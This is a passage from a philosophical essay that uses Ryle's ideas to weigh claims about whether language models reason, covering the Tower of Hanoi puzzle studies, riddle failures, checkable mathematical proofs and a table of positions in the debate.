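So a model that understood the puzzle perfectly but occasionally slipped would also seem to collapse. Yet occasional slips can't fully explain the results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve. If it were equally likely to slip at every move, whatever the number of disks, adding disks shouldn't affect how soon it went wrong.

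Lawsen then asked several models to write a short computer program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all of the programs worked. He didn't have the money to run many trials. Many textbooks also include programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so the models may have reproduced one from their training data. His result does suggest why putting the method in the prompt didn't help, since the models could probably already produce it.

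He concludes that the researchers failed to distinguish "reasoning from typing". That seems too generous to the models. Ryle insisted that someone can know a recipe and still be unable to cook. A model that can write out the rule for moving the disks, but can't apply it 255 times, knows something about the puzzle but lacks a skill. Whether we say it can reason about the Tower of Hanoi depends on whether we are asking about the knowledge or the skill.

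Failure at one task doesn't show that a model can't reason at others. In an old riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy hurt in a crash that killed his father, because the boy is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models gave that answer even in a version where the mother died in the crash. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with people who say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though it was Noah who built it. Reading a question too quickly doesn't show that a person never thinks. Apple's researchers call their puzzles a narrow slice of reasoning, and they tested models from early 2025, so we can't tell from their results where later models fail.

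### What a proof can settle

Mathematics is a better place to look for successes, because a proof can be checked. According to Millière and Buckner, the best models are increasingly good at advanced competition problems that require a valid proof, though models that could solve them have still made mistakes on variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, and a program can check one written in a suitable formal language, so we don't have to trust the model or the company that made it. When a company announces that its model has solved a problem, we should wait until somebody outside the company has checked the proof before accepting the claim.

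A model's valid proof of something new would show that models can produce a long and correct argument. It would also show that the model hadn't copied the whole proof from its training text, though it might have copied parts. Boghossian could accept the proof and still ask whether the model took one line to support the next. Kambhampati and colleagues could accept it too, because checking the proof doesn't check the pages of working that the model wrote first, which might be full of mistakes.

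### Processions and accompaniments

People on both sides of this argument sometimes assume either that thinking is a procession of inner words or images, or that something hidden has to accompany the words. Ryle rejected both ideas.

| Position | Does it rely on either picture? |
|---|---|
| Models produce words without meaning | On a hidden accompaniment, if the missing intention is an event behind the words. On neither, if the objection is only to the model's history |
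| Language isn't thought, so models don't think | On a hidden accompaniment, since it calls thinking a "separate and distinct" process |
| Chains of thought aren't thoughts | On neither, for the most part. The argument about "aha" assumes that the word should report a hidden change |
| Reasoning requires taking premises to support a conclusion | On a hidden accompaniment, if taking is a further mental act. On neither, if it is a readiness |
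| Models think by association | On something close to a procession, if thinking is one idea calling up the next |
| Models are general reasoners because they learned language | On neither, since the evidence is how well they draw conclusions |
| Imitating reasoning is reasoning | On neither, if the imitation gets the model to its answer. On a procession, if sounding right is enough |
| Models answer questions, so they have beliefs | On neither |
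| Models have internal states that work like beliefs | On neither, if a state counts because of what it does. On a hidden accompaniment, if it counts because it is inside |
| Reasoning and believing are dispositions | On neither |
| Models collapse on hard puzzles, so their thinking is an illusion | Partly on a procession, since it treats the written chains as the models' thoughts and their length as effort |
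| The puzzles tested typing, not reasoning | On a hidden accompaniment, if the model's understanding is something apart from all that it writes |

Most of these positions can be restated without relying on either picture, and the restated version is usually better. Riley's position is the hardest to repair because his argument depends on thinking being a separate process that language models leave out.

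Ryle seldom seems to come up in this debate. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it is "simply a category error" to talk of understanding in language models, which sounds like Ryle, but they don't mention him. *Deflating Deflationism*, by Grzankowski and colleagues, doesn't mention him in its main text either. It does discuss Dennett, who was Ryle's student at Oxford, so some of Ryle's ideas may have reached them that way. The sceptics' category error is different from Ryle's. They mean that a language model is the wrong sort of thing to understand anything, as a stone is the wrong sort of thing to be asleep. Ryle's foreign visitor, by contrast, was right that Oxford had a university, but she looked for it as one more building.
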